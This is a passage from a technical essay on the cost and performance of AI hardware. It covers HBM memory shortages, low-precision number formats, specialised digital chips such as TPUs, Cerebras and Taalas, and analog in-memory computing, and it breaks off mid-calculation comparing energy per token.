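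Memory makers need about two years to build a new factory, even on an aggressive schedule, according to the memory analyst Jim Handy, whom 许 cites. Handy says the industry had little spare capacity because, for more than a decade, makers could meet rising demand by shrinking their cells, so they built few new factories. Cells now shrink slowly, so additional memory has to come from additional wafers, which makes shortages harder to end. An HBM wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes as a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

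The shortage should ease as new factories open, and the sevenfold increase should then mostly disappear. It is less clear whether the 1.35-fold increase before 2026 will last. Ma and Patterson expect HBM to keep getting more expensive relative to ordinary DRAM in the long run. But HBM has been scarce since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so part of that earlier increase may also have come from higher profit margins for the makers.

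Cheaper substitutes could limit the damage. One is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as HBM4, with the same read bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to begin a read, so it doesn't suit the KV cache, which changes with every token. It could hold the weights of a finished model, since those never change. JEDEC has also released a standard, SPHBM4, that puts the usual HBM dies on a different base die so that manufacturers can mount them without advanced packaging, which is also scarce.

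### A forecast of GPT-5 in 2040

In 2023 Constantin argued that the memory wall might soon stop AI training from growing. Over 20 years, computing speed had increased 90,000-fold but DRAM bandwidth only 30-fold. A six-month training run would already spend about two and a half months moving data to and from memory. Constantin calculated that if this time could at most double, usable compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Bandwidth alone would grow by about the same amount if it kept increasing at its past rate of 18.5 percent a year.

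Constantin described the result as a world that gets GPT-5 in 2040. The forecast applied only if memory was the binding limit, and the essay listed ways around that limit. One was FlashAttention, which reads memory less often and tripled the training speed of GPT-2. If such methods eased the memory bottleneck by a factor of ten or more, Constantin expected compute to grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030.

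OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The name proves little, since the company could have given it to any model, but training compute also passed the 3-fold limit years before 2030. Leading models now take about 10^26 FLOP to train, five to ten times as much as GPT-4.

The main error was Constantin's assumption, stated in a footnote, that the batch size stays constant. In training, a batch is the set of examples a model processes before it updates its weights. Doubling the batch halves the number of times the chips have to read and update the weights for the same amount of text. By the roofline rule, a B200 in the 70-billion-weight example has to process only 280 tokens each time it reads the weights to reach its peak speed. Training batches contain millions of tokens, spread over many chips. Chips also have to move intermediate results during training, so they still wait for data at times,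 but the wait doesn't have to grow with the model.

Bandwidth also grew faster than the 20-year trend. Rubin has 5.7 times the bandwidth of the H100, Nvidia's best chip when Constantin wrote, so a single chip's bandwidth has already passed the 3-fold limit for 2030. A package with 80 terabytes a second would exceed the 17-fold limit for 2040 about ten years early.

Developers also use far more chips, each with its own memory. When a model is spread over twice as many chips, they can read its weights twice as fast, until communication between the chips becomes the bottleneck. Constantin rejected this approach because of the time that training spends on memory, but within that limit, adding chips shortens the time. The AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and Epoch AI finds that the total has grown 4.1-fold a year.

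The memory wall matters more for running models than for training them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reasoning models write many more tokens per question, which shifts more AI work to token generation, where memory bandwidth limits speed. Better software can reduce the memory each token needs, but Handy doubts that this will reduce spending on memory. If a new method cut the requirement to a sixth, he expects the large cloud companies would process six times as many tokens on the same budget.

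## Lower precision and specialised digital chips

Chip designers can get more computation from the same transistors and memory by storing each number in fewer bits, or by building the chip for a narrower kind of work. These two methods account for most of Nvidia's performance gains since 2012, so future prices depend heavily on how much more improvement either can provide.

### Why halving the bits only doubles the speed

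The number of transistors in a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, because the circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues counted has 16 AND gates and 12 adders, or 368 transistors. A 16-bit multiplier with the same layout has 256 AND gates and 240 adders, or 8,000 transistors, about 22 times as many.

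AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, in which some bits (the mantissa) hold the digits and others (the exponent) hold the magnitude. To multiply two such numbers, a circuit multiplies the mantissas but only adds the exponents. Multiplying the mantissas takes 121 one-bit products in FP16, 16 in FP8 and 4 in FP4.

Actual chips speed up far less than that. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia technical report, the GB200 is four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the GB300 is six times as fast. The circuits around the multiplier limit the speedup. The wires that feed it carry a fixed number of bits per tick, so halving the size of the numbers only doubles how many arrive. The adder that sums the products works at higher precision whatever the size of the inputs. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly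 doubles a chip's speed.

### How four bits can be enough

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. It is useful because each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. The chip divides every number in the block by the factor that turns the largest into 6, rounds the results, and stores the factor alongside them.

Giving each small block of weights its own scale factor limits the rounding error that one extreme weight can cause. In a made-up example, the largest weight in a block is 0.12, so the scale factor is 0.02. A weight of 0.047 becomes 2.35, which rounds to 2 and stands for 0.04. If the whole table shared one factor and contained a weight of 3, the factor would be 0.5, and the weight of 0.047 would become 0.094 and round to zero.

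The 8-bit scale factor adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number in total. An older format, MXFP4, uses 4.25 because 32 numbers share each factor. But its factors must be powers of two, so a factor can be almost twice as large as it should be. In that case, the largest number in the block is scaled to just above 3, and the values 4 and 6 go unused.

Training is harder to do in low precision than running a finished model, because it depends on gradients, the small corrections that training makes to the weights. If the chip always rounded gradients to the nearest value, the errors could add up in one direction. Nvidia's method rounds them at random, so 2.35 becomes 2 in 65 percent of cases and 3 in the rest, and the average stays correct. It also mixes the numbers in a group before rounding, which spreads an extreme value over all of them, and keeps about 15 percent of the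 network in higher precision.

With this method, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, ended slightly more than 1.5 percent above that of an 8-bit version. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, with 56.7 against 59.5, though Nvidia suspects noise in the test.

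*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. At three points Nvidia copied the model and trained the copy for another 74 billion tokens in 16-bit arithmetic. On average, the copies' loss was less than 0.4 percent lower than that of the model trained in 4 bits. But the copies had also learned in 4 bits until they were switched, so they are only a proxy for a model trained in 16 bits throughout. Training later became unstable, and switching to 16 bits did not fix it, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause.

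### Can the last layers go to 4 bits too?

Long training runs do not yet work with every layer in 4 bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best published techniques to train an 8-billion-parameter model. With every layer in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15 percent of layers in 16 bits, it ran to a trillion tokens, and the model ended less than 1.2 percent behind a 16-bit model. Weaker methods often looked better early on, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens, so short trials are a poor guide to which method will work.

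*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt, arguing that part of the error from low precision never goes away. Earlier formulas treated low precision as if it made a model smaller or its training data scarcer, which a developer could offset with a larger model or more data. In the paper's simplest example, the best value for a weight is 0.25 but the format allows only whole numbers. Training keeps nudging the weight back and forth across the rounding boundary, so its rounded value cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0. However long training lasts, the average loss is three times what it would be if the rounded value stayed at 0.

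If low precision causes some error that more training compute can't remove, higher precision becomes more worthwhile as compute grows, because the other sources of error shrink. Assuming that 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 16-bit, by the formula 8 bits throughout is the better choice from about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the 10^26 or so now used to train leading models.

Nvidia's large run used roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, over a hundred times the threshold, and its loss gap was smaller than those of Nvidia's smaller models. This shows that 4-bit training works at scale, but not that it was the cheapest way to reach the same quality, which is what the formula concerns. A weakness of the formula is that it comes from models with at most 0.9 billion parameters, and the threshold is about 250 times the compute of the largest of those training runs.

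### Below four bits

The most popular format below 4 bits is ternary, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. It takes 1.58 bits per weight (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and multiplying an input by a weight means adding the input, subtracting it or skipping it.

Using fewer bits per weight lets the same memory hold more weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) models this tradeoff by assigning each precision an effective model size, which rises with the number of bits but levels off. Halving the bits is worthwhile if the effective size falls by less than half. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites a study, ParetoQ, in which ternary and 2-bit models were more accurate for their size than 4-bit or 1-bit ones. Developers have since made ternary models with up to 27 billion parameters.

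According to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), ParetoQ found that models at 2 bits or fewer need more training tokens, and that spending about 90 percent of the training budget in full precision before switching to low precision works better than training in low precision from the start. Converting a finished model to low precision takes much less computation but can reduce accuracy. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) tested conversion on reasoning models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and found that small models and mixture-of-experts models lose more accuracy than others.

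Ternary weights mainly save memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have no arithmetic circuits for formats below 4 bits, so they would have to unpack the weights before multiplying. A model with 70 billion ternary weights fills 14 gigabytes, instead of 35 at 4 bits, and a B200 could read it in 1.7 milliseconds instead of 4.4. Faster reading helps a chatbot with few users but does little for training or for large batches, where arithmetic is the limit.

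The arithmetic supports Epoch AI's judgement that most of the easy gains from lower precision were gone by 2025. Going from 32 bits to 4 made numbers eight times shorter. Going from 4 bits to ternary would make them 2.5 times shorter, and even going to 1 bit, the shortest possible format, would make them only four times shorter.

### Overhead per operation

A specialised chip saves transistors and energy by leaving out whatever its task doesn't need. Ho and colleagues estimate that such unneeded circuitry gives the H100 an overhead of roughly a factor of ten. They count 148,000 transistors per 16-bit operation, 31 times the 4,800 in a bare multiplier. The ratio falls to about ten if a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic.

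The estimate is rough and needs two corrections. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations, so the H100 has twice as many transistors per multiplier as per operation, which raises the overhead. But the full gate count for a 16-bit multiplier is 8,000 rather than 4,800, which lowers it. With both corrections, the overhead is about twelvefold.

Designers can't remove all of this. Instruction handling, the most obvious waste, already takes only about 11 percent of the energy by Dally's figures. Much of the rest goes to storing numbers and moving them to the multipliers. Dally, Turakhia and Han note in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that memory typically takes up most of the area and power even in specialised chips.

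Removing it all would not make chips much cheaper either. The processor dies account for less than $960 of a B200's $6,400 production cost, so dies a tenth of the size would save at most $860. Designers could instead fill the same dies with ten times as many multipliers, but then memory would have to deliver numbers ten times as fast. The more ambitious designs therefore try to fetch fewer numbers from memory, or none.

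### Systolic arrays

Google's TPU multiplies tables of numbers in a systolic array, a grid of cells that each contain a multiplier and an adder. Each cell first loads one weight and keeps it. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right every clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. The finished sums come out at the bottom.

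A chip with a 256-by-256 grid of cells reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications. It does 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle but fetches only 256 new inputs, and no cell needs its own instructions. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) reports that Google's first TPU, built on a 28-nanometre process, ran neural networks with 80 times the energy efficiency of ordinary processors.

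The grid works well only for large, regular tables. If a table is only 100 columns wide, 61 percent of the example grid's cells sit idle. Programmers have to arrange their models to fit the grid, and work that isn't table multiplication needs separate circuits.

Epoch AI puts the price-performance of a recent version, the TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, about six times that of an H100. Google rates the chip at 9.2 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second, which implies a price of about $4,100. That is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's margin. At its production cost of $6,400, Nvidia's B200 would reach 5.6 × 10^12, better than the TPU. This comparison slightly favours Nvidia, because Google's cost includes its partners' margin, but Google's advantage seems to come mostly from not paying Nvidia's margin and hardly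 at all from the systolic array. Amazon's Trainium2, which Epoch AI also counts at procurement cost, has 4.4 times the price-performance of an H100.

Nvidia's own chips now multiply small tables in a single instruction, so the two designs have grown more alike.

### Weights in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras, two American companies, keep a model's weights in SRAM on the processor, which avoids slower reads from HBM. Cerebras does this by making one chip from nearly a whole wafer. According to *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024), the company's WSE-3 chip has 4 trillion transistors, 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of memory and 57 times the area of an H100.

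At launch, Cerebras advertised 1,800 tokens a second for each user of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and Willison's test reached 1,833. With 16-bit weights, the model takes up 16 gigabytes. The chip has to read all the weights for each token, so 1,800 tokens a second requires reading 29 terabytes a second, 3.6 times what a B200's HBM can deliver. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports about 600 tokens a second for Groq on the same model.

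SRAM makes this speed expensive. The WSE-3 is made on a 5-nanometre wafer, which costs about $16,000 at the rumoured prices. That is $360 per gigabyte of SRAM before packaging, compared with $15 for the HBM in a B200, although the wafer also includes all the arithmetic circuits. Epoch AI's price series doesn't cover either company. A ratio in CNX Software (2026) implies that a Cerebras system draws about 25 kilowatts, the same as 25 ordinary AI chips.

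These chips can run any model that fits in their memory, but that memory is limited. Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and needs at least four wafers. Groq's first chip has only 230 megabytes of SRAM, so even at 8 bits the same model would need more than 300 of them. Users' conversations are stored in the same memory. After loading the 8-billion-parameter model, a WSE-3 has room for 28 users with a one-gigabyte cache each, while a B200 has room for 176. The design suits customers who will pay extra for fast answers.

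### One model per chip

The Canadian start-up Taalas avoids reading weights altogether by building them into the chip's circuit at the factory. Its HC1 chip can therefore run only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In an interview with The Next Platform (2026), co-founder Ljubisa Bajic described a scheme in which one transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication that goes with them. A small SRAM holds the users' caches.

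Taalas says the HC1 has an area of 815 square millimetres, almost the same as the H100, and 53 billion transistors made on an older 6-nanometre process. The chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Notebookcheck reports that a B200 generated 353 in Taalas's own tests, which makes the HC1 48 times as fast. The server draws 2.5 kilowatts. CNX Software reports that the HC1 is about ten times as fast as the Cerebras chip, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build.

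The 48-fold figure compares speeds for a single user, the B200's weakest case. In conversations of the length Taalas tested, with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, each user's cache averages about 0.2 gigabytes. A B200 could serve 880 such users at once and write up to 37,000 tokens a second in total. At the 30 percent of peak bandwidth implied by Epoch AI's model of real test runs, it would write about 11,000. If the HC1 serves one user at a time, its total output is therefore about the same as a B200's. But the HC1 doesn't use HBM or advanced packaging, which make up more than 60 percent of the B200's production cost, so it could still be much cheaper per token.

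The HC1 is fast because its circuits don't have to wait for weights to load. Writing 17,000 tokens a second with 8 billion weights takes only 2.7 × 10^14 operations a second, about a quarter of an H100's peak at 16 bits.

But the chip can never run another model. Customers can only change the length of the context and add small adjustments to the weights. The Kaitchup, whose author works for Taalas as a contractor, reports that the 3- to 6-bit weights also make the model's answers clearly worse. If better models appear, a chip that could last five years may be unwanted after one, which would make its hardware cost per token five times as high. Taalas tries to limit this risk by turning a model into a chip design in about two months, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026).

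Large models are another obstacle. Bajic expects the next generation to hold 20 billion parameters per chip, so a trillion-parameter model would need 50 chips, each with different weights and therefore its own masks. AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. The fixed chips could then handle steady demand for one model while GPUs run everything else.

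### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued in 2019 that specialisation can't replace better transistors for long. They measured its contribution by dividing out the improvement that came from the transistors:

specialisation return = total gain / gain from better transistors

From 2012 to 2016, the performance per square millimetre of dedicated Bitcoin mining chips rose 510-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7. Specialisation had brought a much larger gain earlier, when mining moved to dedicated chips, but that move could happen only once. It accounts for roughly a factor of 1,000 in the best mining chips' total advantage over an ordinary processor of the same area, which is about 600,000-fold.

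Other uses followed the same pattern. The frame rates of graphics chips rose 13- to 16-fold over several generations, but the specialisation return stayed between 1.0 and 1.6. Early neural-network chips did better, with a return of up to 6, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this to level off as the field matured. They reasoned that there are only so many ways to lay out a given calculation in hardware. Computer Architecture Today adds that running more calculations in parallel doesn't avoid this limit, because parallel circuits take more transistors. Assuming that the 5-nanometre process would be the last, Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected that the reprogrammable neural-network chips they studied could become only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster.

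That assumption was wrong. TSMC has since introduced N3 and N2, so the projected limits no longer apply. The argument behind them has to be tested separately, and Nvidia's history is mixed evidence for it. From the K20X to the H100, speed rose a thousandfold by Dally's figures, while the transistor count rose only 11-fold. Each transistor therefore did about 90 times as much, compared with 1.7 times for Bitcoin chips. (Fuchs and Wentzlaff also attribute some gains to faster transistors, which would reduce the 90 somewhat.) Bitcoin miners must compute one fixed function exactly, whereas AI developers could change the calculation, above all by using shorter numbers.

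More recent chips fit the argument better. Nvidia's published transistor counts and peak speeds give the following:

| Chip | Transistors | 16-bit operations per second per transistor | Same, at the chip's lowest floating-point precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 54 billion | 5,800 | 5,800 (16-bit) |
| H100 (2022) | 80 billion | 12,400 | 25,000 (8-bit) |
| B200 (2024) | 208 billion | 10,800 | 43,000 (4-bit) |
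| Rubin (2026) | 336 billion | 11,900 | 104,000 (4-bit) |

A transistor in Rubin does no more 16-bit work than one in the H100, so all of the growth in 16-bit speed since 2022 has come from using more transistors, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff would predict. The gains in the last column come from using shorter numbers and giving more of the chip to the circuits that process them. Designers can't shorten numbers many more times, and the gains from giving these circuits more of the chip will end when 4-bit circuits have all the space they can use.

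The HC1 shows that a new kind of chip can still bring a large improvement, even on an older process than the H100's. But it also leaves less overhead for later chips to remove. A chip that doesn't decode instructions for each multiplication or fetch weights still has to read every user's cache and do the arithmetic, and improving those steps depends on better memory and better transistors.

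## Analog computing inside memory

A digital chip fetches each weight from memory, multiplies it in one circuit and adds the product to others in the next. In analog in-memory computing, the cell that stores a weight also multiplies it and a shared wire adds the products, so the weight never moves.

Each cell acts as a resistor with an adjustable conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The cells sit in a grid. Each row wire carries an input as a voltage, and each column wire collects an output as a current. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage across it. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so each column delivers a sum of products. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances in microsiemens (µS), a grid of four cells works like this:

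| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.2 V) | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 40 µS gives 8 µA |
| Row 2 (0.1 V) | 30 µS gives 3 µA | 20 µS gives 2 µA |
| Current in the column | 5 µA | 10 µA |

The grid multiplies two inputs by a 2 × 2 table of weights in one step. A 512 × 512 grid does 262,144 multiplications in one step. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store each weight in two cells on different columns and subtract one current from the other.

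### What it costs to read the answer

The rest of the model runs on digital circuits, so the chip needs converters at both edges of the grid. Those that turn the output currents back into bits usually cost the most, according to *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (2024). A converter reads a column once, however many rows contribute to it, so a taller grid spreads the cost over more products:

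energy per product = energy in the cell + energy per conversion / number of rows

But a taller grid also needs a converter with more bits. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (Andrulis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) pairs sums of 128 products with a 6-bit converter and adds one bit each time the number of products quadruples. Positive and negative products partly cancel, so quadrupling their number typically only doubles the range of the sum, and one more bit doubles the number of steps, which keeps them the same size.

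The benefit of a taller grid therefore depends on what an extra bit costs. In a simple converter, each bit roughly doubles the energy. Once thermal noise is the limit, each bit takes about four times the power, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026), because halving the effect of random noise takes four times the energy. If a 6-bit conversion takes 1 picojoule (a made-up figure), the converter's energy per product is:

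| Rows | Bits | If each bit doubles the energy | If each bit quadruples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6 | 7.8 fJ | 7.8 fJ |
| 512 | 7 | 3.9 fJ | 7.8 fJ |
| 2,048 | 8 | 2.0 fJ | 7.8 fJ |
| 8,192 | 9 | 1.0 fJ | 7.8 fJ |

Once noise determines the energy needed per bit, a taller grid saves no energy. Tall grids also waste energy on small layers, which fill only some of the rows but still need the finer converter. Andrulis and colleagues found that sums of 512 to 2,048 products used the least energy over a whole image-recognition network.

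These converters discard the finest detail of each sum. Reading the full sum would take far more bits, for example 13 for a column of 256 cells with 32 levels each. Wire resistance also limits the size of a grid, because it reduces the voltage that reaches the farthest cells.

### Noise, drift and rewriting

Analog circuits pass errors on because, unlike digital circuits, they don't restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1. Programming never sets a conductance exactly, every reading adds random noise, and in some materials the conductance drifts after programming. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on resistive memory with 6-bit converters. One day after programming, the model's average test score had fallen from 74.4 to 27.0 percent.

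The proposed remedy changes how the chip represents the calculation. Like Nvidia's 4-bit training, it mixes the numbers so that no extreme value stands out, then undoes the mixing digitally after the grid has finished computing. It also subtracts the average input beforehand and adds its contribution back afterwards. In the simulation, the method raised Phi-4's score to 72.2 percent without retraining.

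Rewriting the weights is harder. Cells that hold a weight without power, such as flash and phase-change memory, take time and energy to program, and they wear out. Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, conclude that an analog chip using such cells must hold every weight before it starts work. It therefore needs room for the whole model, whereas a GPU can pass a large model through the same arithmetic circuits piece by piece.

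Storing a large model's weights this way takes a lot of silicon. The chip that Ambrogio and colleagues built at IBM stores about 66,000 weights per square millimetre, including the area of its circuits. At that density, a model with 70 billion weights would cover about a square metre, roughly the area of 1,300 H100 dies. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that the start-up TetraMem has finished designing a chip that can hold 64 million 4-bit weights, so the same model would need about 1,100 of them. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes making the weights impossible to reprogram so that more of them fit in the same space, as Taalas did with digital circuits.

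### What measured chips have done

IBM's speech chip has 35 million phase-change cells in 34 grids. Each cell contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when glassy, and electrical pulses set the mixture. The chip recognised spoken keywords correctly 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.8 percent for software. In a larger test, on speech transcription, IBM spread a network of 45 million weights over more than 140 million cells on five chips. The system reached 98.1 percent of the software's accuracy, and the grids did about 99 percent of the operations. The chip has no digital processors of its own, so other hardware did the rest.

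A second IBM chip from 2023 does include digital circuits, along with 64 grids of 256 × 256 cells. IBM Research reports that the chip correctly classified 92.8 percent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test. *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* puts the chip's efficiency at 9.8 × 10^12 operations per joule.

The most important result of 2026 is the density of a chip from IBM and Micron, described in *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The chip joins a logic die to stacked flash memory and stores 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, about 70 times as many as the speech chip. The team loaded a network of 11 million weights and got 96.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.4 percent in software. On a version with 100 classes, the network got 76.6 percent, compared with 79.8 percent in software. The errors were about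 as large as those from rounding the weights to between 3 and 4 bits.

At this density, the 70-billion-weight model would cover 14,600 square millimetres, the area of 18 H100 dies. Almost all of that area is converters and control circuits; memory takes up only 0.25 of the 5 square millimetres used to calculate the density. The team used flexible test circuits and expects purpose-built ones to be considerably smaller.

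Density has improved much faster than efficiency:

| Hardware | Operations per joule | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| IBM speech chip (2023) | 2.0 × 10^13 | One grid with its converters |
| IBM speech chip (2023) | up to 1.2 × 10^13 | Whole chip, measured |
| IBM 64-grid chip (2023) | 9.8 × 10^12 | Chip, measured on matrix products |
| IBM and Micron flash chip (2026) | up to 4.2 × 10^12 | Grids and their circuits, measured |
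| TetraMem MLX300 (2026) | 5–8 × 10^13 | Company target |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit (2022) | 2.8 × 10^12 | Whole chip, rated peak |
| Nvidia Rubin, 8-bit (2026) | 0.8–1.0 × 10^13 | Whole chip, rated peak |

In 2023, IBM's speech chip did about four times as many operations per joule as the H100, on an older manufacturing process. Rubin has since nearly matched it. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) reports that EnCharge is aiming for 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, or 2.4 × 10^13 per joule. That target is in the same range as the best measured results.

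Narayanan and colleagues also list a digital chip from 2026 that computes inside SRAM and does 6.3 × 10^13 8-bit operations per joule, more than any of the analog chips they compare. It holds only about 128,000 weights, and the figure excludes the energy used to reload them. Even so, the result suggests that much of the saving comes from computing close to the memory, which doesn't require analog arithmetic.

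Simulations of complete systems predict much higher efficiency. Ambrogio and colleagues cite a projection of 40 to 140 times the efficiency of a leading GPU, but it relies on design assumptions that nobody had yet shown in hardware. The grids also can't do all of a system's work, and IBM Research's *Tile efficiency is not system efficiency* identifies the remaining auxiliary operations as a bottleneck. An older survey, *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021), found that AI chips based on new kinds of devices mostly performed worse than digital ones and showed no trend of progress. Density has improved since then, but the efficiency figures still show no clear upward trend.

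### Language models on noisy hardware

Language models are much larger than the models in these chip tests, so most of the evidence about them comes from simulation. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) applied the noise they had measured on IBM's 64-grid chip to the weights of Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Its average score on nine tests fell from 70.0 to 62.0 percent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 79.9 to 58.5 percent.

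The team then trained the model to tolerate noise. They added random errors to the weights during training and clipped extreme weights, so that the typical weight used more of the available conductance range. The average score under noise rose to 66.2 percent and the GSM8K score to 71.4, even with inputs and outputs rounded to 8 bits. A digital version with 4-bit weights and similar input rounding averaged 65.7. For a model trained this way, noise on this scale is therefore about as harmful as 4-bit rounding. The extra training used 20 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the original amount, and took about ten days on 96 older Nvidia GPUs.

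Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) came closer to a hardware test in *Beyond Autoregression*. They ran the matrix products of 8-billion-parameter models on a cluster of 16 flash chips and everything else on digital hardware, so the experiment doesn't show that a complete model can run on the chips. Llama-3, which had no special training for noise, dropped from 74.8 to 51.2 percent on GSM8K. By the paper's provisional threshold, it could tolerate only a fifth of the noise in the experiment.

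LLaDA, a diffusion language model, lost much less, falling from 70.2 to 62.8 percent. In an ordinary language model, an early mistake stays in the text that all later tokens depend on. A diffusion model starts with a masked passage, fills in the tokens it is most confident about, and leaves uncertain ones until it has more context. When Feng and colleagues made smaller diffusion models finalize a token early, the text that followed went wrong far more often. Doubling the number of steps reduced LLaDA's relative loss from 10.5 to 3.9 percent, but also doubled the time and energy.

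### Attention in analog circuits

Attention is the part of a language model that compares each new token with the KV cache. The cache changes too often to be kept in memory that is slow to write. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes a circuit that stores the cache in gain cells. Each cell holds a number as charge on a capacitor and uses separate transistors to read it without destroying it. The charge leaks away within milliseconds in ordinary silicon, but newer materials can hold it for seconds.

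The design avoids most converters by passing signals between its grids as pulses of varying length. It limits the grids to 64 × 64 cells because of wire resistance. The team adapted GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to the circuit's errors. In simulation, the adapted model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's on five tests, but it scored 27.9 percent, compared with the original's 32.6 percent, on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

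All the energy figures come from circuit simulations too. One attention head, a unit that does one such comparison, uses 6.1 nanojoules per token with a window of 1,024 tokens. According to the preprint, this is 90,000 times less than a consumer GPU, the RTX 4090, uses. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), which Manea co-wrote, gives a smaller saving of up to about 10,000 times.

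Both comparisons overstate the circuit's advantage, because a GPU running such a small model for one user is almost idle. The head's two grids multiply 131,072 stored numbers per token. Counting the additions too, the head performs 4.3 × 10^13 operations per joule, two to three times Rubin's rated peak at 4 bits. The larger gain comes from avoiding memory reads, since reading the same numbers from HBM4 at 8 bits each would take about 3.1 microjoules, 500 times the analog head's total energy use.

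Area is again the difficulty. With the newer materials, a head and its part of the cache would cover 0.5 square millimetres. Serving a user whose cache holds a billion numbers would take 3,800 square millimetres of chip, the area of nearly five H100 dies, unless manufacturers can stack the cells in many layers.

### Random samples from thermal noise

Noise is useful when a program needs random samples, which digital chips have to calculate. In a suitable circuit, heat makes the voltages fluctuate, and low-energy states occur more often. The probability of each state is proportional to e^(-E/kT), where E is the state's energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. An engineer sets the connections so that these probabilities match the desired distribution, then reads the voltages repeatedly to collect samples.

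Two American start-ups are developing such hardware. In 2025, Normal Computing reported a circuit board with eight coupled oscillating circuits that drew samples from bell-curve distributions and inverted small matrices. The connections between the circuits represent the matrix, and its inverse can be calculated from how strongly their voltages fluctuate together. The same year, Extropic published a design for sampling circuits made from ordinary transistors. It estimated that a future device using these circuits could match a GPU on a simple image-generation test with about 1/10,000 of the energy. Neither result involved a large language model, whose work consists mostly of matrix multiplication rather than sampling.

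### Which costs analog could cut

Training is a poor fit for analog memory, as Büchel and colleagues acknowledge, because it changes the weights at every step. Most of the changes are also far smaller than the gap between two conductance levels, so a cell with 16 levels can't record them. Li, Wu and Chen (2026) get around this in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones, adding up the small changes until the total is large enough to program. This could make it practical to adapt a finished model, but not to train a new one.

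A different kind of analog circuit might do part of the training calculation. The Chinese company Anatrix has built a chip that represents a matrix equation as a circuit and reads the solution once the currents settle, in under 100 nanoseconds. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports that the method cut the computation needed to update the parameters of two models, by 92 percent for one and 56 percent for the other. These are the company's figures, and they cover only the update step.

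For inference, the saving depends on how many users share each reading of the weights. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 4-bit weights, which matches the accuracy of the flash chip fairly well. Each token takes 1.4 × 10^11 operations:

flash chip: 1.4 × 10^11 / (4.2 × 10^12) = 0.033 joules

B200, one user: 0.84 for reading the weights + 0.031 for arithmetic = 0.87 joules

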